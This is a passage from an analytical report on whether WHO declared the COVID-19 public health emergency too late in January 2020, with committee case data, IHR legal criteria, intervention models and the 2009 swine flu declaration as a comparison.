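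The Associated Press could not give WHO the audio or transcripts without exposing its sources, and the officials concerned declined to answer questions without seeing or hearing that material. The quotations therefore lack any context those officials might have added. But the quotations are consistent with what Ryan and Van Kerkhove both told reporters on 22 January, that they were still waiting for detailed data from China.

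### What the members heard

The committee had 15 members from 13 countries, including one from China, and met by teleconference. On 22 January it met for four and a half hours and heard presentations by officials from China, Japan, Thailand and South Korea, and then an analysis by WHO staff. The 23 January meeting lasted just over three hours, and the one on 30 January about five.

The table combines three WHO situation reports with the statements WHO published after the meetings, including the *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). The 22 January case and death counts include data only up to the previous day.

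| | 22 January | 23 January | 30 January |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed cases in China | 309 | 557 | 7,711 |
| Confirmed cases elsewhere | 4 in 3 countries | About 10 | 83 in 18 countries |
| Deaths | 6 | 17 | 170, all in China |
| Spread between people in China | Among close contacts and in health care | Fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, second-generation cases outside it | Continuing |
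| Spread between people elsewhere | None known | None known | In 3 countries |
| Estimated R0 | None published | 1.4 to 2.5 | No new estimate |
| Share of cases severe | 23% of those in Wuhan | 25% | 18% |

R0 is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if R0 is above 1, so even the lower end of the range meant that the virus would keep spreading unless something stopped it. But one case leads to about five new cases in the fifth round of infection if R0 is 1.4, and to about 98 if it is 2.5. If each round takes 7.5 days, as Li and colleagues later estimated, the outbreak doubles roughly every 15 days at an R0 of 1.4 and every 6 days at 2.5.

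WHO's figures are sometimes inconsistent. In its 23 January statement, WHO reported that 4% of cases had died, but 17 deaths among 557 cases is 3%. It also reported that 25% of cases were severe, whereas that day's situation report listed 95 severe cases among 571 in China, or 17%. On 30 January, Tedros announced 98 cases outside China and spread between people in four countries, while the committee's statement listed 83 cases and three countries, probably because it used slightly older data.

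The share of cases that were severe was also hard to interpret. On 22 January Ryan explained that the Chinese presentation covered 291 patients who had needed hospital admission, and that there might be many milder infections. If so, the outbreak was larger, and the average infection less dangerous, than the reported figures implied. Imperial College published an estimate that day of about 4,000 cases in Wuhan.

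Between the first two meetings, members received evidence that the virus could keep spreading from person to person. On the evening of 22 January, Ryan and Van Kerkhove told reporters that they had seen no evidence of third- or fourth-generation cases, meaning infections three or four steps along a chain of transmission. On 23 January the Chinese delegation reported fourth-generation cases in Wuhan and some clusters outside Hubei province, but the committee remained divided.

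### The case for waiting

The committee's chair, the French professor Didier Houssin, described the split on 22 January as "50, 50, even", according to Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Update Transcript* (2020). Fifteen people can't divide evenly, so either someone was absent or undecided or he was speaking loosely. WHO's statement does not give the members' individual positions. Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020) reported that after the second day Houssin said members were "sharply divided", and that half of them favoured a declaration because case numbers were rising. Health Policy Watch quoted his summary: "Now is not the time. It's a bit too early."

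Houssin said on 23 January that one reason for waiting was the small number of cases abroad, according to a report from the Japanese agency Kyodo carried by Kazinform. The day before, Van Kerkhove had called it "quite important" that none of the known travellers had infected anyone after arriving. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a global health researcher at the University of Sydney, called the decision unsurprising for the same reason in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO decision not to declare the China coronavirus outbreak*.

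The lack of onward spread was weaker evidence than it seemed, because there had been little time for any spread to appear. The first patient in the United States returned from Wuhan on 15 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). Symptoms in one person typically followed symptoms in the person who infected them by about a week, so anyone that patient infected might have fallen ill only around the time the committee met. Health authorities also isolated the infected travellers they found. The greater danger came from the travellers they had missed, and nobody could observe whom those people were infecting.

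Members also wanted better data. When a reporter from *Science* suggested that the outbreak seemed to meet the criteria Ryan had just described, Houssin replied that the committee had struggled to assess how severe and how transmissible the disease was. He said the information from China was "a little too unprecise" to justify a clear recommendation. He added that the fatality rate appeared much lower than in SARS or MERS, two other coronavirus diseases, and that members needed to know more about it to decide whether the new disease was a major threat.

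China's new containment measures gave members a further reason to wait. On 22 January, the authorities announced that they would close Wuhan's public transport, and Tedros called the second meeting partly so that the committee could consider this. If the lockdown worked, fewer infected people would travel. But the lockdown was also evidence of danger, since a government would not seal off a city of 11 million people over an outbreak it expected to fade. Tom Solomon, who directed a British research unit on emerging infections, told the Science Media Centre that the usual objection to a declaration, the harm to trade and tourism, hardly seemed relevant once China had quarantined 18 million people.

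Finally, several members thought it too early for a PHEIC "given its restrictive and binary nature". Because they could advise only yes or no, they asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. So some members who opposed a declaration still thought the event serious, and the whole committee agreed on 22 January that the situation was urgent.

Other scientists with access to the public evidence were also divided, which makes it harder to call the decision plainly unreasonable. Stephen Griffin of the University of Leeds was surprised that WHO had not declared an emergency, given the fourth-generation spread and the apparently high share of severe cases. Martin Hibberd of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine thought WHO might be trying to avoid a repeat of the criticism it had received for its swine flu declaration.

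WHO's own messages did not make the danger clear. Tedros said on 23 January that the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one. That day's situation report described the global risk as "moderate". WHO later marked this as an error that had appeared in three consecutive reports. Its 30 January report gave the global risk as high.

### Did the outbreak meet the legal definition?

Article 1 sets three conditions: the event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk and possibly need a joint response.

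The event can hardly be called ordinary. A previously unknown virus related to SARS was passing between people, had infected hospital staff and had killed 17 patients. The committee could not yet measure severity, and most infections might have turned out to be mild. Even then the event would have been out of the ordinary, because doctors had found severe illness in about a sixth to a quarter of the confirmed cases and the Chinese government had shut down transport in a major city. On 22 January the members knew less, but they already knew of the six deaths and the 16 infected health workers.

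The second condition requires only a likelihood of harm to other countries. By 22 January, Thailand, Japan, South Korea and the United States had confirmed cases in people who had come from Wuhan. In its advice of 23 January, the committee itself warned that further exported cases "may appear in any country", which comes close to conceding that the condition was met. Those who said it was not met relied on the absence of local transmission abroad, which Ryan had called "a nuanced and very important distinction". Local transmission abroad is relevant to the size of the risk, but Article 1 does not require it. If it did, WHO could declare an emergency only after the virus had begun spreading within a second country, when a warning would be less useful.

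On coordinated response, the definition requires only that the event may need joint international action. The committee assumed that it did when it urged WHO to send an international mission to China and advised all countries to prepare for containment and share their data. Ryan argued that international action was already under way without a PHEIC. This was a reasonable argument that a declaration might add little, but it didn't show that the event failed to meet the definition.

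The outbreak therefore appears to have met the definition on 23 January, and probably on 22 January too, although the evidence for the second condition was thinner then. By that standard, the declaration of 30 January was about a week late. This judgment relies only on evidence that members had at the time. The definition is vague enough that "extraordinary" could be read as requiring proven severity, but that reading would rule out an early declaration for almost any new disease.

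The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reached a similar but more cautious conclusion, that the outbreak was "likely to have met the criteria" by the time of the first meeting. Just before this conclusion, its report lists the four questions in Annex 2, which govern notification and do not define a PHEIC. The conclusion also holds under Article 1, which contains the definition, but the Annex 2 questions support it only indirectly.

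The Panel had a broader complaint about the earlier weeks, when WHO followed its usual practice of advising countries on the balance of existing evidence. The Panel thought WHO could also have told countries to assume that the new virus was spreading between people, even before anyone had confirmed it. It blamed this partly on the IHR, which it called a "conservative instrument" that slows action.

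WHO defended itself in a response to a separate inquiry, the Lancet COVID-19 Commission. It pointed out that on 22 and 23 January, when there were nine cases and no deaths outside China, the committee advised against a declaration and Tedros warned publicly that the outbreak might still become a global emergency. This explains why he followed the advice, but it does not answer the legal criticism, because the IHR require neither a death abroad nor a minimum number of exported cases, and they leave the final decision to the Director-General.

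### What had changed by 30 January

In the week after the second meeting, confirmed cases in China rose 14-fold, largely because laboratories were catching up, and cases elsewhere rose about eightfold. Doctors had now also found transmission between people in three countries outside China, and seven of the 83 patients abroad had not been to China. Tedros, with slightly newer figures, listed Germany, Japan, Vietnam and the United States as countries with such transmission.

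In Rev's *Transcript* (2020) of the press conference, Houssin says that the committee was now "almost unanimously" in favour of declaring an emergency. He cites the rise in cases in China, the spread to more countries, and the "questionable measures" that some governments had taken against travellers. Only the spread to more countries bears directly on the risk to other states. Houssin expected a declaration to let WHO hold the governments that had taken those measures to account, although Article 43 already let WHO question them.

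Tedros said his main reason for declaring the emergency was what was happening in other countries, above all the danger that the virus would reach places with weak health systems. That danger had existed a week earlier, when his committee warned that cases could appear anywhere, but it had since become more visible.

On 28 January, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, taking a list of information requests that his staff had prepared. China agreed to admit an international team of experts, but the mission took place only after WHO had declared an emergency. Youngmee Jee, a South Korean infectious disease specialist who sat on the committee, contrasts this with South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020). In that outbreak, a joint mission went in first, and WHO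 then made no declaration.

Several gaps in the evidence that had troubled members on 22 January remained. The statement of 30 January contains no new estimate of R0 and lists the severity of the disease and the extent of its spread among the subjects that the mission should study. The animal source was still unknown, and nobody outside China had died. The committee acknowledged "many unknowns" but agreed that the outbreak met the criteria.

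### Missing evidence, a misread standard or deference to China?

The lack of data explains much of the committee's hesitation, but not all of it. Houssin gave it as the reason for the split, Ryan publicly asked China for the records he needed to estimate doubling times, and the recordings show that WHO had been asking for weeks. Nobody can fault members for not knowing what the Chinese authorities had withheld. But the committee remained split when the fourth-generation cases came to light on 23 January, and a week later it changed its advice without most of the data it had wanted.

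Waiting for this information also gave the state that held it a reason to release it slowly, because a declaration might embarrass that state. The committee would have done better to treat the gaps themselves as a warning. WHO knew that at least 16 health workers were infected and that it could not find out how, which was worrying in an outbreak of a virus related to SARS.

There is also good evidence that people at the centre of the process misunderstood the standard. Jee writes that a declaration "requires a consensus of committee members", and that WHO did not declare at the first meeting because there was no consensus. The IHR contain no such rule, and she later correctly says the Director-General has the final authority. She also treats the four questions of Annex 2 as the test for a PHEIC. When a reporter asked Ryan what turns a local emergency into an international one, he included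 interference with travel and trade, which belongs to Annex 2, and local transmission in other countries, which appears in neither text. He described temporary recommendations as "more binding" in international law, although the IHR define them as non-binding.

Not all of these mistakes favoured delay. The outbreak easily passed the Annex 2 test on 22 January, so a member who mistook it for the test for a PHEIC should have voted to declare. The more damaging errors were the belief that consensus was required, which let half the committee block a declaration, and the demand for local transmission abroad. WHO's lawyers had briefed members on their roles and responsibilities on the first day, so the confusion about consensus should have been avoidable. Jee was one of fifteen members and wrote in March, so her account can't establish what the others believed when they gave their advice.

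The third explanation is that WHO held back to please China. The Trump administration made this charge, and Tedros's public statements lent it support. On 22 January he called China's cooperation and transparency "very, very commendable", while his staff could not get basic data. On 30 January he said that China was setting a new standard for outbreak response, and he insisted twice that the declaration was not a vote of no confidence. Earlier that month, Ryan had told colleagues that such a lack of cooperation "would not happen in Congo". WHO had publicly criticised Tanzania for less serious failures to cooperate, but it did not publicly criticise China in January.

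The recordings suggest that China withheld information from WHO, and that WHO officials flattered the government in public because they hoped to get more information and feared losing access. The Associated Press concluded that the recordings did not support a charge of collusion. Galea also insisted that WHO could not let China approve information before WHO passed it to other countries. Some outside experts thought the fear of losing access was justified. Kamradt-Scott said that China might even have expelled WHO if the organisation had pushed too hard, but he also thought that Tedros had gone too far and damaged WHO's credibility.

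WHO's praise for China's transparency was deference even if it was tactical, and it gave other governments less reason to suspect that the official count was incomplete. It is much less certain that deference also delayed the declaration. None of the recordings described by the Associated Press contains a Chinese request to hold it back. Tedros reconvened the committee within a day of its first split, and he declared the emergency a week later, when relations with Beijing were just as delicate. The theory would also have to explain why about half of the members from a dozen other countries advised waiting. Some of them may have given China's assurances too much weight, as the attention to the Wuhan lockdown suggests, but they could have done so out of misplaced confidence rather than deference.

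Tedros could have declared an emergency on 23 January with half the committee behind him. He chose to follow the divided committee's advice and wait, and his public statements do not show whether China's likely reaction influenced him. The Independent Panel did not settle the question either. According to Gulf News, it laid no specific blame on China or Tedros, and Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law at Georgetown University, called this a weakness of its report.

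## Would an earlier declaration have changed the course of COVID-19?

A declaration reduces infections only if it leads governments to act sooner and their measures work. Several research groups have modelled earlier measures against COVID-19 and found large benefits. It is much more doubtful that an earlier declaration would have led to earlier measures, because most governments did little in the six weeks after Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January 2020.

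### What governments did before 11 March

On the day of the declaration, the Emergency Committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February 2020 "a lost month". It reported that only a minority of countries mounted a comprehensive response after the declaration, and that a handful of them did so before they had confirmed a case. Many others waited until March, when they already had widespread infection or their hospitals were filling up.

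On 4 February, Tedros told WHO's members of 176 cases in 24 countries outside China. By 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, including China. The February counts were low partly because countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan. A country with undetected local spread would therefore report few cases and see little reason to act.

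Some governments restricted travel quickly but were slow to act at home. On 31 January, the United States announced that it would refuse entry to most foreign nationals who had been in China in the previous 14 days, although the committee had recommended no travel restrictions the day before. Broad social distancing in the United States began only in mid-March.

The declaration also did not lead governments to share supplies. In February, Tedros warned that shortages could delay deliveries of masks and protective suits by four to six months, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). By early March, surgical masks cost six times their earlier price. Italy asked its European partners for masks on 28 February and had still received no reply a week later, while France and Germany were limiting exports of protective equipment.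 Germany cleared exports only on 18 March, which allowed 400,000 masks to go to Italy.

The Panel gives two reasons for the inaction. Most governments did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. An earlier declaration might have alerted governments that had not noticed the danger. It would probably have done less to persuade those waiting for certainty, since the evidence was weaker on 22 January than on 30 January.

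The countries that did best often did not wait for WHO. Some places began screening travellers almost as soon as news of the Wuhan outbreak became public. The Panel studied 28 countries and found that China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam pursued what it calls aggressive containment. After SARS, the Asian countries it hit hardest had set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak.

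The Panel chose its 28 countries to include the best, worst and middling death rates, so it knew the outcomes when it looked for explanations. Geography and earlier experience may account for some of the differences. New Zealand confirmed its first case only on 28 February and entered lockdown on 25 March, which was early in its own outbreak but nearly two months after the declaration.

### The defence that the world had time

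*WHO Secretary-General*, Baek's article for the Asia Business Daily, reports that Tedros answered his critics on 1 May 2020. He said there were only 82 confirmed cases and no deaths outside China when WHO declared the emergency, and that the world had had enough time to respond. WHO's other case counts for the day of the declaration, 83 and 98, support his point equally well.

His argument is about cause, not the legal definition. Even if the declaration was late, the delay did little damage if governments then failed to act on it in the 41 days before WHO used the word "pandemic". Declaring on 22 January would have given them eight more days, but it is not clear that a government that ignored the first 41 would have used them.

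The 82 cases are less reassuring than he suggested. They included only infections that other countries had detected, and Wu and colleagues estimated that some 75,800 people in Wuhan alone had already been infected five days earlier. The small number of cases found abroad also helps explain why governments waited. Even if 41 days were enough for a government that acted promptly, an earlier declaration could still have helped slower ones.

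### What the models of earlier measures found

In March 2020, Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton released a model of China's epidemic, later published in *Nature*. It was an SEIR model, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed (recovered, isolated or dead). Mobile phone data from 340 cities showed how much travel and daily contact had fallen, and the shrinking delay between first symptoms and confirmation showed how quickly health workers were finding patients. The team then reran the model with China's measures starting earlier or later.

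The University of Southampton's *Early and combined interventions crucial in tackling Covid-19 spread in China* (2020) estimates that China had 114,325 cases by the end of February 2020 and would have had 67 times as many without interventions to control the spread.

*Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* describes a similar exercise, using reported infections, deaths and movement data from US counties. The modellers estimated how transmission changed between 15 March and 3 May 2020, then moved all of those changes one or two weeks earlier. The US figures in the table come from the study's first version, released in May 2020.

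| When measures begin | Cases in China by the end of February | Confirmed US cases by 3 May | US deaths by 3 May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% fewer | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% fewer | 89% fewer | 89% fewer |
| One week earlier | 66% fewer | 57% fewer | 54% fewer |
| One week later | 3 times as many | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Two weeks later | 7 times as many | Not modelled | Not modelled |
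| Three weeks later | 18 times as many | Not modelled | Not modelled |

In the United States, starting a week earlier would have prevented about 35,000 deaths by 3 May (95% interval 28,000 to 42,000), and starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 58,000.

Most of the effect in China comes from exponential growth. A 66% reduction means dividing the number of cases by about three, which is roughly the effect of removing one week from an outbreak that doubles every four and a half days. The two- and three-week results correspond to doubling roughly every five days. If the outbreak was growing at about that rate and the measures then stopped it, one can predict reductions of this size without a detailed simulation.

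The models provide weaker evidence about which measures reduced infections and what harm those measures did. The Johns Hopkins review *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* notes that Lai's team assumed that detected patients infected nobody else, which may exaggerate the benefit of finding and isolating them. The team's estimate of total cases may also be considerably too low, because it implies that China detected more than half of them. In *expert reaction to preprint on the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, published by the Science Media Centre, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse objected that earlier measures are clearly better only if the sole aim is to keep the first epidemic small. A fuller comparison would include the social and economic harm the measures cause and what happens after governments lift them.

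*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* uses a model of England to estimate that locking down one week earlier could have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (interval 15,900 to 38,400). But unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward, the second wave could have been larger, because fewer people would have been immune.

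### Why the models do not measure an earlier declaration

All three studies change the date of the measures and leave open what would have caused governments to adopt them sooner.

A declaration on 22 January could have had little effect within China. The authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January, one day after the committee first met, so a declaration at that meeting could have brought the lockdown forward by a day at most. To achieve the 66% reduction that Lai's team modelled, China would have had to start its measures around 16 January, when it was still publicly reporting no clear evidence of spread between people. Earlier openness and action within China could have made that possible.

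In the United States, the measures came about 45 days after the declaration. Attributing the savings in the US model to an earlier declaration assumes that this delay was fixed, so that declaring eight days sooner would have moved the measures from mid-March to early March. American officials seem more likely to have been responding to events in March, including rising US case counts and the crisis in Italy. The modellers also warned that their scenarios were idealised, because uncertainty and economic concerns delay decisions, and people may not follow rules before they see the danger.

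We don't know how much sooner governments would have started their own measures if the declaration had come eight days earlier. The next table shows how much the outcome depends on this. It assumes that the measures work equally well whenever they start, and that the size of the first wave is proportional to the number of infections when they start.

| Share of the eight days passed on | Measures begin earlier by | Reduction if infections double every 5 days | Reduction if infections double every 3 days |
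| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 8 days | 67% | 84% |
| Half | 4 days | 43% | 60% |
| A quarter | 2 days | 24% | 37% |
| A tenth | 0.8 days | 10% | 17% |
| None | 0 days | 0% | 0% |

An earlier declaration would probably have made almost no difference to many countries. Those that watched Wuhan closely had begun to act before WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, and those that waited for infections at home would have acted at nearly the same time whenever WHO declared. An earlier declaration was most likely to help governments that were worried enough to listen to WHO but had not yet decided what to do, though nobody has shown how many of these there were.

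### What declarations set in motion

Declarations could have a more predictable effect if national laws gave governments new powers or duties once WHO made one, but few laws appear to mention them. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024), a review in *The Lancet*, found that only 16% of the countries studied referred to a PHEIC in national legislation, while 37.5% used the term "pandemic". The abstract gives the sample as 28 countries, but the title's figure of 48 is probably right, because 37.5% of 48 is 18 and 37.5% of 28 is not a whole number. In that case, about eight countries mentioned a PHEIC.

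A law may mention a PHEIC without tying any power to it, so a declaration could automatically change something in fewer than eight countries. The reviewers concluded that their finding "paints a weakened picture" of the IHR, and suggested that writing the term into national law might link declarations more closely to action. In most of the countries they studied, an earlier PHEIC would not have given the government new powers under any law that mentions the term. Governments can still use ordinary emergency powers, but they have to choose to do so.

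The events of March 2020 suggest that the wording of an alert can matter even when it has no legal force. The IHR did not use the word "pandemic" at the time. Yet at least 16 countries announced lockdowns of varying strictness in the week after WHO used the word, according to *Coronavirus* (Clift, 2020), a commentary for the British think tank Chatham House. President Donald Trump mentioned WHO's announcement in passing when he declared a national emergency on 13 March. *Pandemic* (2021), a legal essay, notes that several governments cited the announcement in their own emergency declarations.

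Clift suspects the announcement had some effect, but he accepts that nobody can prove it caused the lockdowns. By 11 March, governments could see the virus spreading around them, and Italy had announced a national lockdown two days earlier. The same difficulty affects almost any comparison of policy before and after a declaration. Directors-General tend to declare emergencies when an outbreak is getting worse, which is when governments would act anyway, so a simple comparison makes declarations look more effective than they are.

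WHO had hesitated to use the word "pandemic" because it feared that governments would think the virus could no longer be stopped and give up on testing, isolation and contact tracing. If Clift is right about the response, that fear was largely mistaken. His account also suggests that PHEICs were less effective because extremely few people recognized the term. Calling the outbreak a pandemic earlier might have done more than declaring a PHEIC earlier, although in January WHO would have been applying the word to an outbreak that was still mostly in one country.

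Laboratories began working on vaccines, treatments and tests once Zhang's team had published the genome on 11 January, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response. That was 19 days before the declaration. WHO followed on 3 February with a response plan that made faster research one of its main aims, as Jee describes. The declaration may have helped to coordinate this research and attract money to it, but the publication of the genome better explains why it began.

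The evidence on money for the wider response is less direct. The Panel lists a lack of immediate funds for buying supplies, especially in poorer countries, among the causes of the shortages in early 2020. One would expect this, since a declaration releases no money by itself. The 2014 Ebola declaration is a different kind of evidence on funding because it came after the epidemic was already large.

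Travel restrictions may have been both a cause and an effect of the declaration. Early restrictions on travellers from China were one of the committee's reasons for making it, and other governments announced restrictions afterwards, against WHO's advice. An earlier declaration might have discouraged some of these measures or prompted others sooner. In Lai's model, bans on travel between Chinese cities reduced cases less than early detection or social distancing did, partly because the virus had already left Hubei. This gives some reason to think that earlier border closures alone would have had limited benefit.

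### Did the eight days matter?

Those who believe timing mattered can point to the travellers who had just left Wuhan. About 23,000 people flew abroad in the week before the city closed, based on the Imperial College team's figure of 3,301 international passengers a day. Symptoms took about five days to appear, so a declaration on 22 January, with advice to trace these passengers, would have reached health officials while many of those infected had no symptoms yet. By 30 January, most of the infected passengers would already have been ill and could have infected others.

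An earlier declaration could also have given hospitals another week to order equipment before prices rose, and countries another week to prepare tests. *Popper's Critical Rationalism as a Response to the Problem of Induction*, a study of prediction early in the pandemic, judges that WHO's hesitation probably contributed "to some degree" to the weak global response. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* notes that independent reviews of both the SARS and COVID-19 responses criticised health authorities for waiting for "sufficient" evidence. But these judgements concern a wider pattern of delay, not specifically the eight days before the declaration.

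The best reason to doubt that an earlier declaration would have changed the pandemic's course is that the committee gave much of the same advice on 23 January without one. Declaring an emergency that day would have added a formal label and non-binding recommendations. When governments received both a week later, most waited until March to act. A declaration backed by only half the committee might also have carried less weight than the nearly unanimous one of 30 January.

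Declaring on 22 January therefore seems unlikely to have prevented the pandemic, or to have moved most national lockdowns by anything close to eight days. A much smaller shift could still have saved many lives. If each of the seven days gained in the English model cut deaths by the same percentage, locking down one day earlier would have avoided about 4,300 deaths in the first wave. Declaring sooner would probably have done little extra harm, since China was about to close Wuhan anyway. Even a small chance of getting a few governments to act a day or two earlier was a good reason to declare on 22 January.

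## Were the swine flu and Zika declarations false alarms?

The case for declaring a COVID-19 emergency early would be weaker if previous quick declarations had done a lot of harm for little gain. Margaret Chan, Tedros's predecessor, made two of her declarations on very little evidence. On 25 April 2009 she declared an emergency over a new influenza virus, and most people who caught it recovered within a week. On 1 February 2016 she declared one over clusters of birth defects and nerve disease whose cause nobody had established.

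### What Chan knew on 25 April 2009

The fullest account of the 2009 decision is WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), by a Review Committee of outside experts led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg. In early April 2009, Mexico was investigating several outbreaks of respiratory illness, including one of 444 cases in a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people. On 12 April it told WHO's regional office that this might be an international emergency. Two children in southern California had recovered from a flu that local laboratories could not identify. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Mexican and Californian viruses were genetically identical.

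By the next day the United States had seven confirmed cases, all mild. Mexico had nearly 1,000 suspected cases and 59 deaths, and many of the severely ill were young and previously healthy. Only 18 of the Mexican patients had tested positive, according to WHO's outbreak notice of 24 April.

The Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 25 April, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it (Hardiman, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, 2012). It found gaps in the information about the patients, the virus and its spread, but still agreed that there was an emergency. That morning, Chan had told reporters that she did not know how many of Mexico City's 800 severe cases were due to the new virus (CIDRAP News, *WHO declares public health emergency as US swine flu cases rise*, 2009).

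The committee therefore reached a consensus with fewer than 30 confirmed cases in two countries. In January 2020 a different committee had more than 560 confirmed cases and split evenly. The outcomes differed partly because governments had spent years planning for a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. A new flu virus that was killing young adults looked like the event they had prepared for. Mexico and the United States had also notified WHO themselves.

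### How the estimate of severity fell

Dividing Mexico's 59 deaths by its 1,000 suspected cases gave a fatality rate of about 6%. Three days later the ratio had hardly changed, with 84 deaths among 1,324 suspected cases of severe pneumonia, according to ReliefWeb (2009). But doctors were mostly counting people sick enough to need a hospital, and nobody knew how many others had been mildly ill at home.

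Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, made this point to CIDRAP News on the day of the declaration. He also warned against taking comfort from the mild American cases. There were very few of them, and the 1918 pandemic had begun with a mild spring wave before turning deadly in late summer.

The next table shows how the figures changed as laboratories tested more people. The figures for 4 May come from WHO's *Influenza A (H1N1) virus* (2009) and the others from the Review Committee. The first Mexican figure consists mostly of suspected cases and the rest are confirmed.

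| Date | Cases and deaths in Mexico | Deaths per 100 cases | Cases and deaths in the United States | Deaths per 100 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 April | About 1,000 and 59 | 6 | 7 and 0 | 0 |
| 4 May | 590 and 25 | 4.2 | 226 and 1 | 0.4 |
| 18 May | 3,103 and 68 | 2.2 | 5,123 and 5 | 0.1 |

On 11 May 2009 Christophe Fraser and colleagues at Imperial College published an estimate based on infected travellers, an approach that an Imperial team later used for Wuhan. They estimated that Mexico had about 23,000 infections by late April and that about 0.4% were fatal, with a range of 0.3% to 1.8%. Even this fatality rate proved too high. The CDC later estimated that the United States had 60.8 million cases and about 12,500 deaths in the first year, or one death in roughly 4,900 cases. The first crude Mexican figure was about 300 times the US rate.

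A reassuring estimate existed 16 days after the declaration, but it did not end the worry. A study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals found that 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August, scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the eventual estimate of American deaths.

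Laboratories worldwide had confirmed about 18,500 swine flu deaths by August 2010, but many people died without being tested. In 2012, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues at the CDC estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year, with a range of about 152,000 to 575,000. That is close to the low end of WHO's later estimate for seasonal flu, 290,000 to 650,000 deaths a year. But seasonal flu mostly kills old people, while about 80% of those who died in Dawood's estimate were under 65.

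Counting years of life lost therefore makes the pandemic look worse. Cécile Viboud and colleagues estimated in 2010 that people in the United States had lost between 334,000 and 1,973,000 years of life to it by the end of 2009. The low end is comparable to a bad season of ordinary flu, and the high end to the 1968 pandemic.

### The emergency was not the pandemic

Much of the later argument confused the PHEIC declaration with WHO's separate decision to declare a pandemic. In 2009 WHO also used a six-phase pandemic scale for influenza planning, based on how far a virus had spread. When Chan declared the emergency, the committee advised her to leave the scale at phase 3. She raised it to phase 4 on 27 April, to phase 5 on 29 April and to phase 6, a full pandemic, only on 11 June. By then more than 70 countries had reported cases.

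Chan asked little of countries when she declared the emergency. She advised them to watch for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness and severe pneumonia. She later advised sick people to delay travel and recommended against closing borders. The expensive step was the move to phase 6, which triggered advance contracts that some governments had signed with vaccine makers.

Phase 6 meant that the virus was spreading in communities in at least two of WHO's regions, not that it was dangerous. Keiji Fukuda, who led WHO's response, told reporters this two days before the announcement, and Chan described the pandemic as moderate when she announced it. But one of WHO's web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO changed such pages without notice or explanation, and critics suspected that it had rewritten the definition so that a mild virus would qualify.

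### The charges of 2010 and the reply

In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators from across the continent, adopted a resolution on the handling of the pandemic. It accused WHO and European health authorities of wasting large sums of public money and frightening people without justification. The same month the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 pandemic guidance had done paid work for makers of flu drugs and vaccines, and that WHO had not published those ties.

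WHO was in a poor position to answer, because it was also keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. It usually named expert advisers only after they had finished their work, to protect them from outside pressure. This does little harm when a panel meets for a day, but the 2009 committee served for more than 15 months. Hardiman, who worked at WHO, concedes that the secrecy "was not helpful".

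WHO released the committee members' names on 10 August 2010, the day the emergency ended. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists declared interests for five members and one adviser. One member had consulted for five drug and vaccine makers, for less than $10,000 each, and his research unit had received a grant from Sanofi Pasteur. Two others ran laboratories that did contract work for vaccine companies. Another advised the airlines' trade association, which stood to gain more from open borders than from vaccine sales. WHO had disclosed these interests within the committee and judged that none justified excluding anyone, but the public could not check that judgement for over a year.

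The Review Committee heard from critics, including Fiona Godlee, the *BMJ*'s editor, and Paul Flynn, a British member of the Council of Europe's assembly. It read internal documents and interviewed WHO staff, committee members and company representatives. It found no evidence that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for its secrecy, its weak handling of conflicts of interest, its lack of any consistent measure of severity and its failure to admit that some of the criticism was fair.

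The timing supports the finding on industry influence. If WHO had wanted to trigger the contracts, it could have moved to phase 6 sooner, but it waited until community spread in several regions was undeniable. Some governments may have helped delay that move. Katz (2009), in *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, noted in May that several countries with many cases were still describing them all as imported. Subtler influence is harder to rule out. Scientists who spend their careers on influenza, partly with industry money, may come to rate its dangers highly without anyone asking them to. The Review Committee's explanation was that public health officials prefer to err on the side of safety, which would have led to the same decisions.

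### Estimate, declaration or measures?

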